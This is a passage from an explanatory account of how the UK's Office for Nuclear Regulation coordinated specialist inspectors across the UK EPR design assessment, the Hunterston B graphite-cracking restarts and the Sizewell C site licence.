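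ONR's *Summary of the detailed design assessment* (2011) describes four steps, the first of which was preparation. In Step 2 the inspectors examined the designers' main safety claims, in Step 3 the arguments behind them, and in Step 4 a sample of the evidence. The inspectors could therefore tell the designers about a weak claim before anyone had spent years collecting evidence for it.

ONR divided the work into security and 15 technical topics, including a "cross-cutting" topic for matters that belonged to no single discipline. Step 4 produced 17 assessment reports, because fault studies needed two, and the summary report combined their conclusions into one decision. By then the designers had supplied over 3,500 documents and the regulators had asked over 1,600 formal technical questions. The four steps took more than four years, longer than planned. ONR blamed the delay partly on its own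 early shortage of staff and partly on the difficulty of getting the designers to understand what a British safety case required.

Inspectors had three grades of formal challenge. A Technical Query asked for information, a Regulatory Observation asked for further justification, and a Regulatory Issue warned that the matter could stop the design from passing. (This is a narrower use of "regulatory issue" than in ONR's present database, where the term covers minor shortfalls too.)

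At the end of Step 4, ONR could issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation, refuse one, or issue an interim confirmation listing "GDA Issues". These were significant problems that ONR thought the designers could solve, and they had to be solved before anyone built the safety-related parts of the reactor. ONR left less urgent points, called Assessment Findings, to the future holder of the site licence, and the UK EPR had 484 of these.

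### The dispute over the control systems

A reactor's control systems run the plant in normal conditions, for example by adjusting its power. Its protection systems take over when conditions leave the normal range, and may shut the reactor down or start emergency cooling. A failed control system can cause the fault that the protection system must handle, so one failure should not disable both.

Each of the UK EPR's two computer platforms handled both protection and control. Teleperm XS ran the main protection system and the main reactor controls. The SPPA-T2000, a Siemens platform, ran the backup protection and the screens from which operators controlled the plant. The same company had originally developed both platforms.

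In April 2009, HSE raised a Regulatory Issue in a letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), calling the architecture "overly complex". One objection was that less important systems could send commands to more important ones. Usual British practice allows messages to travel only from a safety system to systems of a lower safety class, so that a fault in ordinary control equipment cannot interfere with a shutdown. HSE also cited this one-way rule as a security principle.

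Another objection was that the reliability claims were too high. The designers claimed that the main protection system would fail once in every 100,000 times it was needed, and the backup platform once in every 10,000. Nuclear standards and guidance normally allow no claim better than one failure in 10,000 for a computer-based system, even one of the highest safety class. The backup platform was of a lower class, and as far as HSE knew, Siemens had not developed it to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

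Such claims are hard to support by testing. An engineer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, because 0.9999 to the power of 30,000 is about 0.05. A claim of less than once in 100,000 demands needs about 300,000 tests. In both cases, every test has to resemble the faults that the system would meet in service.

The two claims were even more ambitious when combined, because multiplying them implies that both systems would fail together only once in a billion demands. HSE compared this with Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurised water reactor, where the equivalent claim for the most frequent faults was once in 10 million. The UK EPR claim was a hundred times stronger, even though Sizewell B's backup was less likely to share a fault with the main system because it was simpler hardware rather than another computer.

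The multiplication assumes that the two systems fail independently, as did the first calculation for the two cooling pumps. If one in every hundred failures of the main system came from something that also disabled the backup, such as a mistake in a shared specification, both would fail together at least once in 10 million demands, a hundred times more often than claimed.

HSE's third main objection was that the control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class. If the ordinary screens failed, operators would have to switch to a backup panel of a lower class than HSE expected.

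HSE suggested a hardware backup protection system, which the EPR under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland had. Both that reactor and the version proposed for the United States had displays of the highest safety class. HSE took this as a sign that such systems were reasonably practicable, which made it hard for EDF and AREVA to argue that the cost in Britain would be grossly disproportionate.

### The joint statement and the changes to the design

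HSE sent its letter to the French regulator, ASN, and planned to share it with the Finnish and American authorities. On 2 November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009), which states that the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle" because its control and safety systems were heavily interconnected. By then the companies had agreed to change the architecture in all three countries.

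The regulators allowed different solutions, including different backups, provided that they achieved equally high levels of safety. Each regulator therefore remained responsible for its own judgement. But once two other regulators had made the same complaint, one of them in EDF's home country, it was much harder for the designers to treat the complaint as peculiar to Britain.

For the UK EPR, the designers made four main changes:

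- a backup protection system that used no computers
- one-way communication from the main protection system to systems of lower class
- displays and manual controls of the highest class in the control room
- lower reliability claims for the computer-based systems

The regulator closed the Regulatory Issue in November 2010. In a public letter quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, it said it was satisfied that the designers had addressed "the majority of the key actions". It downgraded the remaining work to a Regulatory Observation, which it still called "very challenging", according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. An AREVA executive welcomed the closure of "the only main issue relating to the EPR reactor".

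That was optimistic, because when Step 4 ended a year later, control and instrumentation still had six GDA Issues, including one called "Absence of Adequate C&I Architecture". The designers had agreed on what to build but had not yet shown it would be good enough. The new backup, for example, was mostly a commitment with limited design detail.

### What the other disciplines had to decide

Control and instrumentation inspectors can judge whether two systems share software, sensors or power supplies, but deciding which faults need a second system also requires knowing how often each fault happens and what it does to the reactor.

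The case for a second, different means of protection is much stronger for frequent faults than for rare ones. Suppose the normal water supply to the steam generators fails once a year, and the only protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. The reactor would then face this fault without protection once in 10,000 years. With the same system, a pipe break that happens once in 10,000 years would go unprotected only once in 100 million years.

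Fault studies inspectors made this point in their own GDA Issue, which required the designers to show that every safety function had a diverse backup for all frequent faults. The designers had already shown this for many faults, but ONR's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) refers to nine areas where they had not. The designers responded with new analysis and, in some areas, changes to the protection systems. For example, the backup computer system would now shut the reactor down when the coolant pumps ran too slowly, even if the main protection system had failed. Fault studies inspectors had to judge whether a shutdown signal like this would protect the fuel, and control and instrumentation inspectors whether its sensors were different enough from those of the main system. The ONR inspector who assessed the response linked it to two of the control and instrumentation Issues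 and to a cross-cutting one.

Inspectors of probabilistic safety analysis asked the designers to rerun their risk model with different assumptions about the reliability and independence of the control systems. In its 2009 letter, HSE had concluded from the designers' results that more credible figures would probably raise the estimated risk close to or beyond the Basic Safety Levels, the minimum standard ONR expects a new plant to meet.

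According to the 2011 summary, ONR disagreed with the probabilistic model's assumptions about reliability and independence, and when the designers used acceptable ones, the analysis "clearly pointed to the need for additional protection". By the end of Step 4, ONR found that the probabilistic analysis met its expectations, and it raised no GDA Issues on that topic. A probabilistic specialist who checked only the model's logic and arithmetic, which were not at fault, could have approved it even though its most important inputs were wrong, because the people able to challenge those inputs worked in another discipline.

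Human factors inspectors had to consider what the crew could do, because better displays help only if they notice that the ordinary ones have failed, move to the right panel and know what to do there. ONR could not settle this in the design review because it had agreed to leave staffing levels, operating procedures and training until there was a company to operate the plant. The designers had also supplied very little of the evidence for their main claims about human performance, and ONR concluded that they had not presented an adequate human factors case.

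The probabilistic model partly reassured ONR because it showed that the plant's safety was not overly sensitive to human error. This evidence is useful, but an analyst can only test how making an operator's error ten times more likely would affect the risk if the model includes that action. ONR complained that the designers' list of safety claims about people was incomplete, so the model may have left out some actions.

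The example of a broken steam generator tube shows how closely the disciplines depended on each other. These tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor and heat the clean water around them into steam. During Step 4 the designers found that the system that tops up the reactor's water could add water faster than a completely broken tube would lose it. The water level would not fall far enough to trigger an automatic shutdown, so the operators might not realise that radioactive water was escaping.

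The designers proposed more reliable radiation detectors, which fall under control and instrumentation. But the plant still relied on an operator to respond to them, so ONR also asked for a human factors analysis in the fault studies Issue. ONR reports that the analysis supported the claims about the operators and led to several changes to the procedures to make their response quicker and more dependable.

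### The cross-cutting topics report

ONR also had to decide what to do with matters that affected many disciplines at once. ONR's *Step 4 Cross-cutting Topics Assessment of the EDF and AREVA UK EPR* (2011) lists nine of them and the discipline that led on each:

| Cross-cutting topic | Lead |
|---|---|
| Severe accidents, in which the core melts | Fault studies |
| Boron dilution, which can restart the nuclear reaction | Fault studies |
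| Smart instruments, which contain chips and software | Control and instrumentation |
| Dropped loads | Internal hazards |
| Source terms, the radioactive material assumed in an analysis | Radiological protection |
| Qualification, the proof that equipment withstands the conditions it may face | Civil engineering |
| Design changes | Cross-cutting report |
| Safety classification | Cross-cutting report |
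| Operating limits, maintenance and testing | Cross-cutting report |

For the first six, the lead discipline coordinated the work and put the results in its own report. The other three had no obvious lead discipline, so ONR treated "cross-cutting" as a separate topic. Its inspector wrote an assessment report and reached a conclusion, like any other specialist.

Designers classify each piece of equipment by its importance to safety, and the class determines how strictly they must design, build and test it. In 2009 HSE noticed that most of the UK EPR's control systems seemed to be classified one category lower than British inspectors would expect. By the end of Step 4, inspectors in control and instrumentation, electrical engineering and structural integrity were all dissatisfied with the classification in their own areas. Separate requests from each discipline could have produced inconsistent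 schemes. ONR instead raised one cross-cutting GDA Issue, which required the designers to apply a single method throughout the plant.

The inspector for design changes examined how the designers controlled them. A new backup system can affect the electrical supply, the control room and the accident analysis, so several chapters of the safety case may have to change. The designers had a procedure for sorting changes by their effect on safety, but ONR could not test it fully because only 16 changes had entered the review. Ten of those were responses to regulators' concerns. The designers said they had carried out their own independent safety assessments of the non-computerised backup and the one-way communication, but they had not shown the regulators the results.

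The arrangement's weakness was that ONR recognised the cross-cutting topics only during Step 4 and never wrote an assessment plan for them. The plans for individual disciplines mentioned them, and the scope grew as inspectors found new lines of inquiry. ONR later made it a rule that inspectors should agree at the start of an assessment how to manage their interfaces. Under that rule, work on any topics they could foresee would have started earlier.

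In a report finished on 18 November 2011, the cross-cutting inspector concluded that the UK EPR was suitable for construction in the UK, subject to further site-specific information and three GDA Issues. These concerned classification, the updating of the safety case after design changes, and the lessons of the Fukushima accident, which happened in March that year, after the designers had made their Step 4 submissions. The summary report of 14 December listed the three Issues with those from the other topics, and the designers had to resolve all of them on the same terms. A cross-cutting finding could therefore delay final acceptance, as could a finding about concrete or steel.

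### Thirty-one issues and how ONR closed them

In December 2011 ONR was "largely satisfied" with the UK EPR and issued an interim confirmation with 31 GDA Issues. Civil engineering and control and instrumentation had six each, fault studies five, internal hazards four, and cross-cutting topics three. Reactor chemistry and structural integrity had two each, and electrical engineering, radiological protection and human factors had one each.

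These numbers are a poor guide to where the problems were. Human factors had only one Issue, but it covered most of the evidence for that discipline. Severe accidents had none, because the reactor chemistry inspectors took over the question of how the plant would remove explosive hydrogen after an accident. The chemistry inspectors passed their questions on boron dilution to the fault studies inspectors, and the structural integrity inspectors passed the consequences of burst tanks and valves to the internal hazards inspectors. Anyone who read only one discipline's report could easily have missed a problem that its inspectors had handed to another discipline.

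For each Issue, the designers wrote a plan listing the documents they would produce and when. ONR then assessed about 450 more documents. As an added check before ONR closed an Issue, somebody had to confirm in writing that the designers had submitted everything they had promised and identified all the necessary modifications, that ONR had reviewed the submissions, that no queries were outstanding, and that the response was adequate. An internal panel, the Assessment Review Group, then challenged the conclusion and made the final decision. The first Issue was closed on 28 March 2012 and the last on 7 December.

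Some Issues raised in one discipline led to large changes in others. One fault studies Issue concerned what would happen if the plant lost a supporting service such as ventilation, cooling water or electrical power. As a result of their analysis, the designers added a storey to two of the safeguard buildings to make room for better equipment, gave the control room a new air conditioning system and moved several valves and pumps to different electrical supplies. In 2011 ONR had thought it "highly unlikely" that the fault studies Issues would lead to significant changes to the plant's layout or safety systems. By the end of the review, the number of design changes had grown from 16 to 82.

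The designers submitted 24 documents on the non-computerised backup. They proposed fairly simple electronics and kept the system's functions as simple as they could. ONR accepted the design, its safety arguments and the plan for proving them. The site licensee would have to complete the final safety case later, because the first system had to be built and tested in a factory first. When the Issue was closed, the designers had a credible basis for the system but did not yet have the evidence that it worked.

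On 13 December 2012, ONR issued the full Design Acceptance Confirmation, its first for any reactor. It was valid for ten years. It did not authorise construction, but it committed ONR not to reopen what the review had covered, except for significant changes, new developments, or matters specific to the site or operator.

ONR accepted the design before it had published some of its reasons. Finishing and reviewing a full assessment report took months, so ONR had adopted the quicker closure process. Its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) appeared in March 2013, three months after the confirmation. The inspectors had done the technical work by the time the panel met, and ONR published a letter as it closed each Issue. But outside engineers could not check the full reasoning on the control systems until the report appeared.

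### Design assessment since the UK EPR

ONR kept the four steps for the UK ABWR, a boiling water reactor from Japan, and has since reduced them to three: initiation, fundamental assessment and detailed assessment. A designer can now stop after the second step with a statement of what the regulators have found, but must complete the third to get a Design Acceptance Confirmation. Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company developing a small pressurised water reactor, entered the process in April 2022 and began the detailed assessment in July 2024.

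## Cracked graphite at Hunterston B

In the UK EPR review, specialists passed problems to one another while the reactor was still a design. At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, specialists had to assess two working reactors whose graphite cores were cracking with age. Between August 2019 and April 2021, ONR made four decisions that let the operator, EDF, restart the reactors for a few months at a time. The specialists assessed different parts of the problem, and some could reach a conclusion only by assuming that a colleague in another discipline was right.

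### What the graphite does

Hunterston B has two advanced gas-cooled reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the project assessment report for one of the restarts, describes each core as a stack of about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, each 825 mm high and 460 mm across. The graphite slows the neutrons, which keeps the reaction going. The bricks also form the vertical channels that hold the fuel and guide the cooling gas. Control rods, which absorb neutrons and shut the reactor down, slide through separate bricks between the fuel channels. Graphite keys fit into slots in neighbouring bricks and keep the channels in line.

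Years of radiation make the bricks shrink. Stress builds up around the slots, and late in the reactor's life, cracks start there and run the full height of the brick. A brick with one crack less than 6 mm wide behaves much like an intact one. Two cracks split a brick into halves, and three or more split it into pieces that can move separately.

The main worry was that, if enough bricks had broken apart, an earthquake might bend the channels so far that the control rods could not get in. A reactor that fails to shut down could release a large amount of radioactive material. EDF therefore had to show that every rod would still enter the core after an earthquake of a severity expected once in 10,000 years. Cracked bricks could also snag the fuel during refuelling, or shed debris that blocked the flow of gas past it.

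### More cracks than expected

In the safety case in force in early 2018, EDF had shown that the core would work safely with up to 700 cracked bricks, and it intended to stay below 350 to leave a margin. In March 2018 it shut down Reactor 3 and inspected a sample of the channels.

EDF had decided beforehand that it would need a new safety case if it found more than 13 newly cracked bricks. It found 25, according to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019), the graphite inspector's assessment report. Fourteen had cracked from their own slots, as expected. The other eleven had cracked because cracks in neighbouring bricks had opened and forced them apart, which EDF had not allowed for in its forecasts.

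EDF estimated with 99.9% confidence that the whole core had at most 505 cracked bricks. That confidence level assumes the computer model is right, so it does not account for any kind of cracking missing from the model, as this kind had been. Reactor 3 stayed shut for more than two years while EDF wrote a new safety case.

Reactor 4 was about nine months younger. EDF shut it down in October 2018, inspected 34 channels and estimated that the whole core had 319 cracked bricks. That was within the limit of 350, but the core would soon have exceeded the limit if the reactor had kept running. EDF asked ONR to accept higher limits.

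### The four restart decisions

| ONR's decision | Reactor | Running time allowed | Cracked bricks forecast by the end | Number EDF argued was tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 4 | About 4 months | Fewer than Reactor 3's 505 | 1,331 |
| August 2020 | 3 | About 6 months | 781 | 1,331 |
| September 2020 | 4 | About 6 months | 767 | 1,331 |
| April 2021 | 3 and 4 | About 6 months each | 947 and 929 | 1,900 |

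ONR limited running time by the total energy the core had produced since it first started, so a reactor used up its allowance only while running. Reactor 4 ran under the first permission from August to December 2019. Nuclear Engineering International dates the last permission to 13 April 2021. That permission covered the final period of generation, because EDF had already announced that it would start removing the station's fuel by 7 January 2022.

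The damage was less serious than the totals in the table suggest. Of the 781 cracked bricks forecast for Reactor 3 in 2020, about 600 were expected to have a single crack less than 6 mm wide. Bricks with two or more cracks mattered much more, and EDF forecast 49 of those against a tolerable number of 300.

### What the specialists concluded

For the restart of Reactor 3 in August 2020, the lead inspector sought advice from three disciplines.

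The civil engineering inspector assessed EDF's model of the concrete pressure vessel, which surrounds the core, is more than three metres thick and transmits ground shaking to the graphite. The inspector found that the method was conventional, generally followed relevant good practice and used a suitably severe earthquake.

The graphite inspector, a structural integrity specialist, judged that EDF had forecast the cracking cautiously and that the control rods would enter the core both in normal running and in the earthquake. The fault studies inspector considered whether the core could still perform its safety functions: letting rods and fuel move, directing the cooling gas and slowing neutrons. This inspector also supported the restart, on conditions that depended on the graphite inspector.

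The two graphite assessment reports rated EDF's submission amber because ONR needed a lot of extra evidence to finish its assessment. The lead inspector still recommended granting permission, since EDF had by then supplied that evidence.

A month later, ONR made a new assessment of only the graphite for Reactor 4. The civil engineering and fault studies inspectors confirmed that their findings on Reactor 3 applied equally to Reactor 4 (ONR, *Agreement to EC 367341*, 2020). The main difference between the cores was a group of about 30 bricks in Reactor 4 that shrank more than the rest, and only the graphite inspector had to allow for it.

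For the final period, ONR added an external hazards inspector. EDF had used an estimate of earthquake shaking made for Hinkley Point, in Somerset, and argued that shaking at Hunterston would be no worse. In ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021), the lead inspector reports that this inspector found the argument had several shortfalls against relevant good practice but accepted its conclusion for the frequencies that mattered to the core.

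### How one conclusion fed the next

By 2021 the argument that the reactor would shut down in an earthquake had five steps:

1. External hazards: how hard could the ground shake?
2. Civil engineering: how much of that shaking would reach the core?
3. Graphite: how many bricks would have cracked by then, and how badly?
4. Graphite: how far would the channels bend, and would the rods still fit?
5. Fault studies: with the rods in, would the fuel stay safe?

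An error in an early step affects all the later ones. If EDF had again left out a kind of cracking, its model would have started with too few broken bricks and could have predicted channels that were too straight. The graphite inspector might then have accepted that the rods would enter, and the fault studies inspector would have relied on that conclusion.

ONR's *Fault Studies Assessment of the Hunterston B R4 Return to Service* (2019) states that the fault studies inspector saw no need to assess the consequences of a less reliable shutdown system, because the graphite inspector had concluded that core distortion would not reduce the system's reliability in normal running or an earthquake. This division of work was sensible, but it meant that the fault studies report did not independently check whether the rods would go in, so the three favourable reports gave ONR less assurance than three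 independent ones would have.

In the assessment of Reactor 3, the fault studies inspector turned these assumptions into formal recommendations. Before ONR agreed to the restart, the lead inspector was to confirm that the graphite inspector was satisfied on three points:

- all control rods would enter in normal running and after the earthquake
- cracking would not make fuel significantly more likely to snag
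- debris would not become significantly more likely to block the gas flow

ONR's *Fault Studies Assessment of Hunterston B Power Station Reactor 3 Graphite Core* (2020) is dated 24 June. The lead inspector obtained the confirmations by email on 22 and 31 July and recorded each in the project assessment report of 27 August. In 2021 there were four points to confirm. The new one was whether EDF had an acceptable method for predicting gaps between the graphite sleeves around the fuel. Such gaps could let cooling gas escape from its intended path.

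The fault studies inspector had thus assigned the lead inspector the job of checking interfaces, in writing and with a deadline. ONR's general guidance assigns that job to nobody. This arrangement takes little effort, and other regulators could copy it. However, the graphite inspector was confirming his or her own conclusions, so the emails showed only that the two assessments agreed with each other. The accuracy of the crack forecast still depended on the graphite work alone.

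Sometimes an inspector in one discipline gave a figure to an inspector in another. In 2019 the graphite inspector could not work out how often debris would block the gas entering the fuel, and told the fault studies inspector to assume once in 10,000 years as a precaution. The fault studies inspector then had to decide how serious such a blockage would be. EDF said debris would have to block 16.5% of the flow area before the metal around the fuel reached its temperature limit, but the inspector found too much uncertainty about when that metal would melt and asked for more analysis.

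Two independent studies commissioned by EDF indicated that a blockage of about 17% would not take the metal above its operating limit, let alone melt it, and that 24% would be only slightly worse. The graphite inspector still thought the arguments about where debris would travel were qualitative, and advised giving more weight to the evidence on how much debris the bricks would produce and what it would do. ONR could tolerate a weak estimate of likelihood partly because it now had better evidence about consequences.

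The fault studies inspector also found an interface that EDF's analysis had missed. Tubes called standpipes pass through the top of the pressure vessel, and if one broke, the escaping gas might disturb the core before the control rods had gone in. EDF answered that a broken control rod standpipe would cause no significant distortion, but this relied on the bricks around that rod being intact. The fault studies inspector checked with the graphite inspector, who was confident that they would be, and nobody had seen a crack in those bricks.

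### When the earthquake model changed

Because the disciplines were linked, the graphite inspector also had to reconsider the core when EDF changed its model of the building. For the 2019 restart, EDF had removed some restraints it considered unrealistic from the vessel model, which reduced the predicted forces on the graphite. The civil engineering inspector accepted the change but recommended that the graphite inspector also consider a more severe case.

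But EDF then found two problems with its analysis. An earthquake would rock the core as well as shift it sideways, and the core model had not properly included the rocking. The keys that join each brick to those above and below could also be up to 45% weaker than EDF had assumed. With both corrections and a more cautious vessel model, the calculated number of overloaded keys rose substantially.

An overloaded key might crack the brick it sits in, so the earthquake could leave the core in a worse state than at the start. The forecast of cracks before the earthquake was therefore no longer enough. EDF estimated that the shaking could produce up to 100 more bricks with two or more cracks. With the 49 already forecast for Reactor 3, the total could reach 149, reducing the margin to the tolerable number of 300 from 251 to 151.

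The graphite inspector questioned EDF at length before accepting the smaller margin. The inspector thought EDF's figure of 100 was probably much too high because it left out several factors that would reduce it.

### Margins, inspections and backups

EDF's model of the core could not predict which bricks would crack, so EDF ran it with different random arrangements of the same number of cracks. EDF expressed the resulting distortion of a channel as a fraction of the distortion at which a rod would no longer fit. A value of 0.4, for example, means that the rod must bend 40% as far as it can to fit the channel.

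One worry was that an unlucky arrangement might produce far more distortion than the rest. At the graphite inspector's request, EDF increased the number of arrangements from ten to fifty and found no more of these outliers. This evidence is useful but limited, because if 7% of all possible arrangements were outliers, forty new ones would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). The inspector still thought an arrangement could plausibly double the normal distortion, but accepted the case because the margin in normal running was large enough to absorb a doubling. In the example above, 0.4 would become 0.8, and the rod would still fit.

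ONR also asked for outside advice on the crack forecasts. Statisticians at the Health and Safety Laboratory thought EDF had made reasonable use of the inspection results. But they warned that 99.9% confidence might not cover all the uncertainty about bricks with two or more cracks, because EDF had seen so few. ONR's independent graphite committee objected to the assumption that an intact brick had no chance of breaking into three or more pieces at once. In 2018, inspectors had found a brick with two full cracks and three partial ones in a channel where EDF had found no cracks a year earlier. EDF reran the forecast with such breaks included, and the results stayed within the proposed limits.

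The short running periods limited how much the core could age beyond the available evidence. In 2019 Reactor 4 was allowed to run only to an age Reactor 3 had already passed, so ONR could compare the forecast for Reactor 4 with what EDF had found in Reactor 3's older core. The graphite inspector wrote that this had helped significantly, since EDF had badly underestimated the cracking in Reactor 3.

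No such comparison was possible for Reactor 3, because no other reactor of this type had more cracks. ONR asked for stronger arguments about debris before it would let the reactor restart. It also had EDF update the Reactor 3 forecast with the results of a January 2020 inspection of Reactor 4, which found no new bricks with two or more cracks.

The last permission came while the next inspections were still under way. It was conditional on satisfactory results, which a graphite inspector had to review before either reactor restarted.

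If the ordinary rods jammed, the station had two backups. Twelve of the 81 control rods had extra joints so that they could enter a more distorted channel, and could shut down the reactor and keep it shut down for up to 16 hours. A separate system could then inject nitrogen to keep it shut down for longer. ONR assessed how the nitrogen system would perform in an earthquake, but EDF's main argument relied on every rod entering and did not rely on either backup. Operators of these reactors normally have to show only that shutdown would work with the two most important rods stuck. The fault studies inspector asked for more because the predictions of core distortion were uncertain.

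### Raising the limit

One can object that EDF exceeded its limit of 350 cracks and ONR then let it work to a higher one. If a regulator raises a limit whenever an operator reaches it, the limit does not protect anyone.

ONR answered that the higher figures came from new analysis. For the 2019 restart, EDF doubled the working limit to 700 and raised the tolerable number to 1,331. It reached the second figure by assuming that every fuel brick in five layers of the central core and a fifth of those in the next layer had cracked, then modelled whether the rods would enter. ONR's *Hunterston B Reactor 4* (2019) describes extensive scrutiny of the evidence for this case. Donald Urquhart, a deputy chief inspector, told Utility Week that his inspectors and an independent panel of graphite experts had worked on cracking for years. ONR conceded in a statement quoted by NS Energy that "the longer term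 condition of the reactor remains uncertain", and said EDF would have to justify any further running.

EDF argued against waiting partly on commercial grounds. Keeping Reactor 4 shut would cost it months of electricity sales, it said, and delaying the restart for laboratory tests of its new models would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The fault studies inspector agreed that EDF had taken all reasonably practicable measures. EDF's argument is legitimate under ALARP, but its strength depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate, which relied on the same crack forecasts.

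The objection is stronger against the later decisions. In 2020 EDF dropped the lower working limit and compared the forecast directly with 1,331. The graphite inspector accepted this because the gap was still large. But EDF had not shown any margin beyond 1,331, and the inspector thought its method was "approaching its limit of viability". The inspector advised that any later case should identify the main cautious assumptions and try to measure their combined effect.

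Eight months later EDF had raised the tolerable number to 1,900. It had improved its model of the worst-cracked bricks, updated the modelled earthquake and added friction between the bricks. In 2019 the graphite inspector had said that the lack of friction was probably one of the main reasons to regard the model as cautious. Adding friction made the model more realistic, but part of the higher limit therefore came from using up a safety margin that ONR had previously relied on. The inspectors examined the friction calculation separately and accepted a low value for friction. They were also satisfied with EDF's account of the caution remaining in the model, although the project assessment report gives no figure for its combined effect.

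Other margins had grown by then. EDF's most pessimistic forecast for either reactor was 1,039 cracked bricks, and EDF modelled the graphite with the properties it would have after about two more years at full power. The same limit would have been harder to defend for a run of several years, because errors in the crack forecast would have had time to build up.

ONR also agreed to short runs followed by inspections at Hinkley Point B, Hunterston's sister station. The two stations shared methods, and EDF first included the rocking motion and the weaker keys in a Hinkley Point B case. Sharing methods let inspectors reuse work they had already checked, but a mistake in a shared model could affect four reactors. ONR's *Structural Integrity specialism* still lists the end-of-life condition of graphite cores among the matters that structural integrity inspectors decide.

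## The site licence for Sizewell C

At Hunterston B, ONR combined advice from three or four engineering disciplines. For Sizewell C, a planned power station on the Suffolk coast, it published twelve assessment reports, several of which had little to do with engineering. The inspectors found nothing about the site that should prevent a licence. The application still took almost four years, and for the last two years the main obstacles were an agreement between shareholders and ownership of the land.

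NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd, now called Sizewell C Ltd, applied on 30 June 2020 for a licence to build and run two EPRs. ONR's project assessment report of 8 July 2022, *Assessment of a request by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd*, concluded that the company met almost all the requirements but that ONR should not yet grant the licence. The licence took effect on 7 May 2024 (ONR, *Sizewell C*) and was the first for a new nuclear power project since Hinkley Point C's in 2012 (Sizewell C, 2024).

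A site licence makes its holder legally responsible for safety on the site. The holder still needs separate permission, based on a much fuller safety case, to start building the parts that matter to nuclear safety. ONR had already accepted the EPR design, and the company planned to copy Hinkley Point C wherever it could, so the inspectors concentrated on the site, the company and the differences from Hinkley.

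### The twelve reports

ONR lists these assessments:

| Report | Main question |
|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | Can the station get a reliable grid connection? |
| Mechanical engineering | Can cooling and ventilation work at this site? |
| Civil engineering | Will the ground support the buildings? |
| Internal hazards | Could an accident on the site spread, or reach Sizewell B next door? |
| External hazards | Can the station withstand local floods, earthquakes and weather? |
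| Conventional and fire safety | Will construction workers be safe? |
| Safety case delivery strategy | Does the company have a sound plan for writing the full safety case? |
| Site activities and licence compliance | Can it comply with the 36 standard licence conditions? |
| Organisational capability | Can this company lead and manage safety? |
| Legal matters | Does it control the land, and do other authorities object? |
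| Nuclear matter and liabilities | Can it manage radioactive sources and contaminated ground? |
| Security | Does its security plan meet the regulations? |

In ten of these reports, the inspectors raised no objection to the licence. The exceptions were organisational capability and legal matters.

ONR planned the interfaces between the engineering reports better than it had in the UK EPR review. The company made six claims about the site, and ONR drew up a table of which disciplines would assess each one. It assigned the claim about the grid to electrical engineering alone and the claim about cooling to four disciplines. It made internal hazards the main discipline, and external hazards the second, for the claim that the new station would not undermine Sizewell B's safety case. Some inspectors went beyond their allocation. For example, the mechanical engineering inspector also considered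 the site's geology, because it affects how hard an earthquake would shake the equipment.

### Assessing a company

ONR's *Organisational Capability assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) covers ten topics, including governance, staffing, training, safety culture, suppliers and internal challenge. Different specialist inspectors led the topics and reached their own conclusions, which the report combines.

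The inspectors looked for a policy, enough competent people to carry it out, written procedures, and evidence that staff followed them. For example, they assessed whether the company could act as an "intelligent customer", meaning that it could specify its contractors' work and judge whether the result was acceptable. To judge this, ONR read the policy, watched the responsible committee at work and asked staff whether their training had been useful.

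For governance, the sample included seven meetings with the company, two planned inspections and interviews with selected board members. The inspectors also read committee papers and looked through the risk register. In February 2021 they had raised a regulatory issue because the executives did not share a clear understanding of how the business would work. The company responded by recruiting safety, technical and commercial directors, and ONR closed the issue that July.

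The company wanted 85% of people in key safety posts to have met their training requirements. Its own figures suggested that far fewer had, though staff still had to check the data by hand. Copying Hinkley Point C also carried a risk, because that project had admitted weaknesses in overseeing manufacturers and dealing with counterfeit parts. The inspectors checked that the new company had a way to avoid repeating them.

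The serious problem was in the shareholders' agreement, which ONR reviewed in December 2021. The investors had set up a holding company above the applicant, and the agreement gave the holding company control of key policies on safety and security. Under the Nuclear Installations Act, the licence holder has absolute responsibility for complying with the licence conditions, so the applicant would have been answerable for policies that the holding company could set.

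The applicant accepted this but said it could not change the agreement until the government decided whether to invest. In March 2022 it wrote to ONR, promising to correct the problem, put its safety director on the board and review the board's membership. The inspectors were content with the plan and had found the arrangements in the individual topics adequate for that stage of the project, but they still rated the submission red and recommended against a licence.

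### The land

ONR's *Licensing and legal assessment of an application by NNB GenCo (SZC) Ltd* (2023) covers the company's rights over the site, two of the licence conditions, and consultations with the Environment Agency and the government. ONR's licensing specialists met the company every quarter for two years and reviewed its report on land titles and other people's rights over the site.

They found the company's plans sound, but the company did not yet own the land. It had agreed the terms of an option to buy the land from EDF's nuclear generation company, which runs Sizewell B. It was unlikely to have the money to use the option before the final investment decision, which it expected in 2024.

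The specialists rated this red as well and recommended deferring the licence. Without the land, the company could not control what happened on the site. ONR also had no confidence that the company would keep its commitment to give up the licence if it failed to raise the money after getting it. The specialists warned that this would in effect leave an "orphaned" nuclear site.

### Why promises were not enough

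ONR accepted promises on several engineering matters. The internal hazards inspector found that if one of the new station's turbines broke apart, fragments might hit Sizewell B. The company promised to study ways to prevent this, including physical barriers, and the inspector supported the licence.

The difference is mainly timing. No turbine would run for years, and ONR could stop construction if the company's answer was inadequate. But a licensee's legal duties begin on the first day of the licence, and it can't carry them out without control of its policies and its land. The applicant also depended on other parties to keep these two promises, because only the shareholders could change their agreement and paying for the land required new funding.

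The delay brought little safety benefit. ONR itself expected no significant increase in risk before the final investment decision, and both problems were likely to disappear once the money arrived. But the delay probably did little harm, since the company could not build the station without the money. The alternative was to license a company that lacked the control it needed and hope that the investors would fix this later.

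The case is a good argument for treating organisation and ownership as specialisms. An electrical or civil engineer would have had little reason to ask for a shareholders' agreement, and might not have recognised the problem in it. The inspectors who read it could recommend against a licence in their own right, even though their colleagues had written ten favourable reports.

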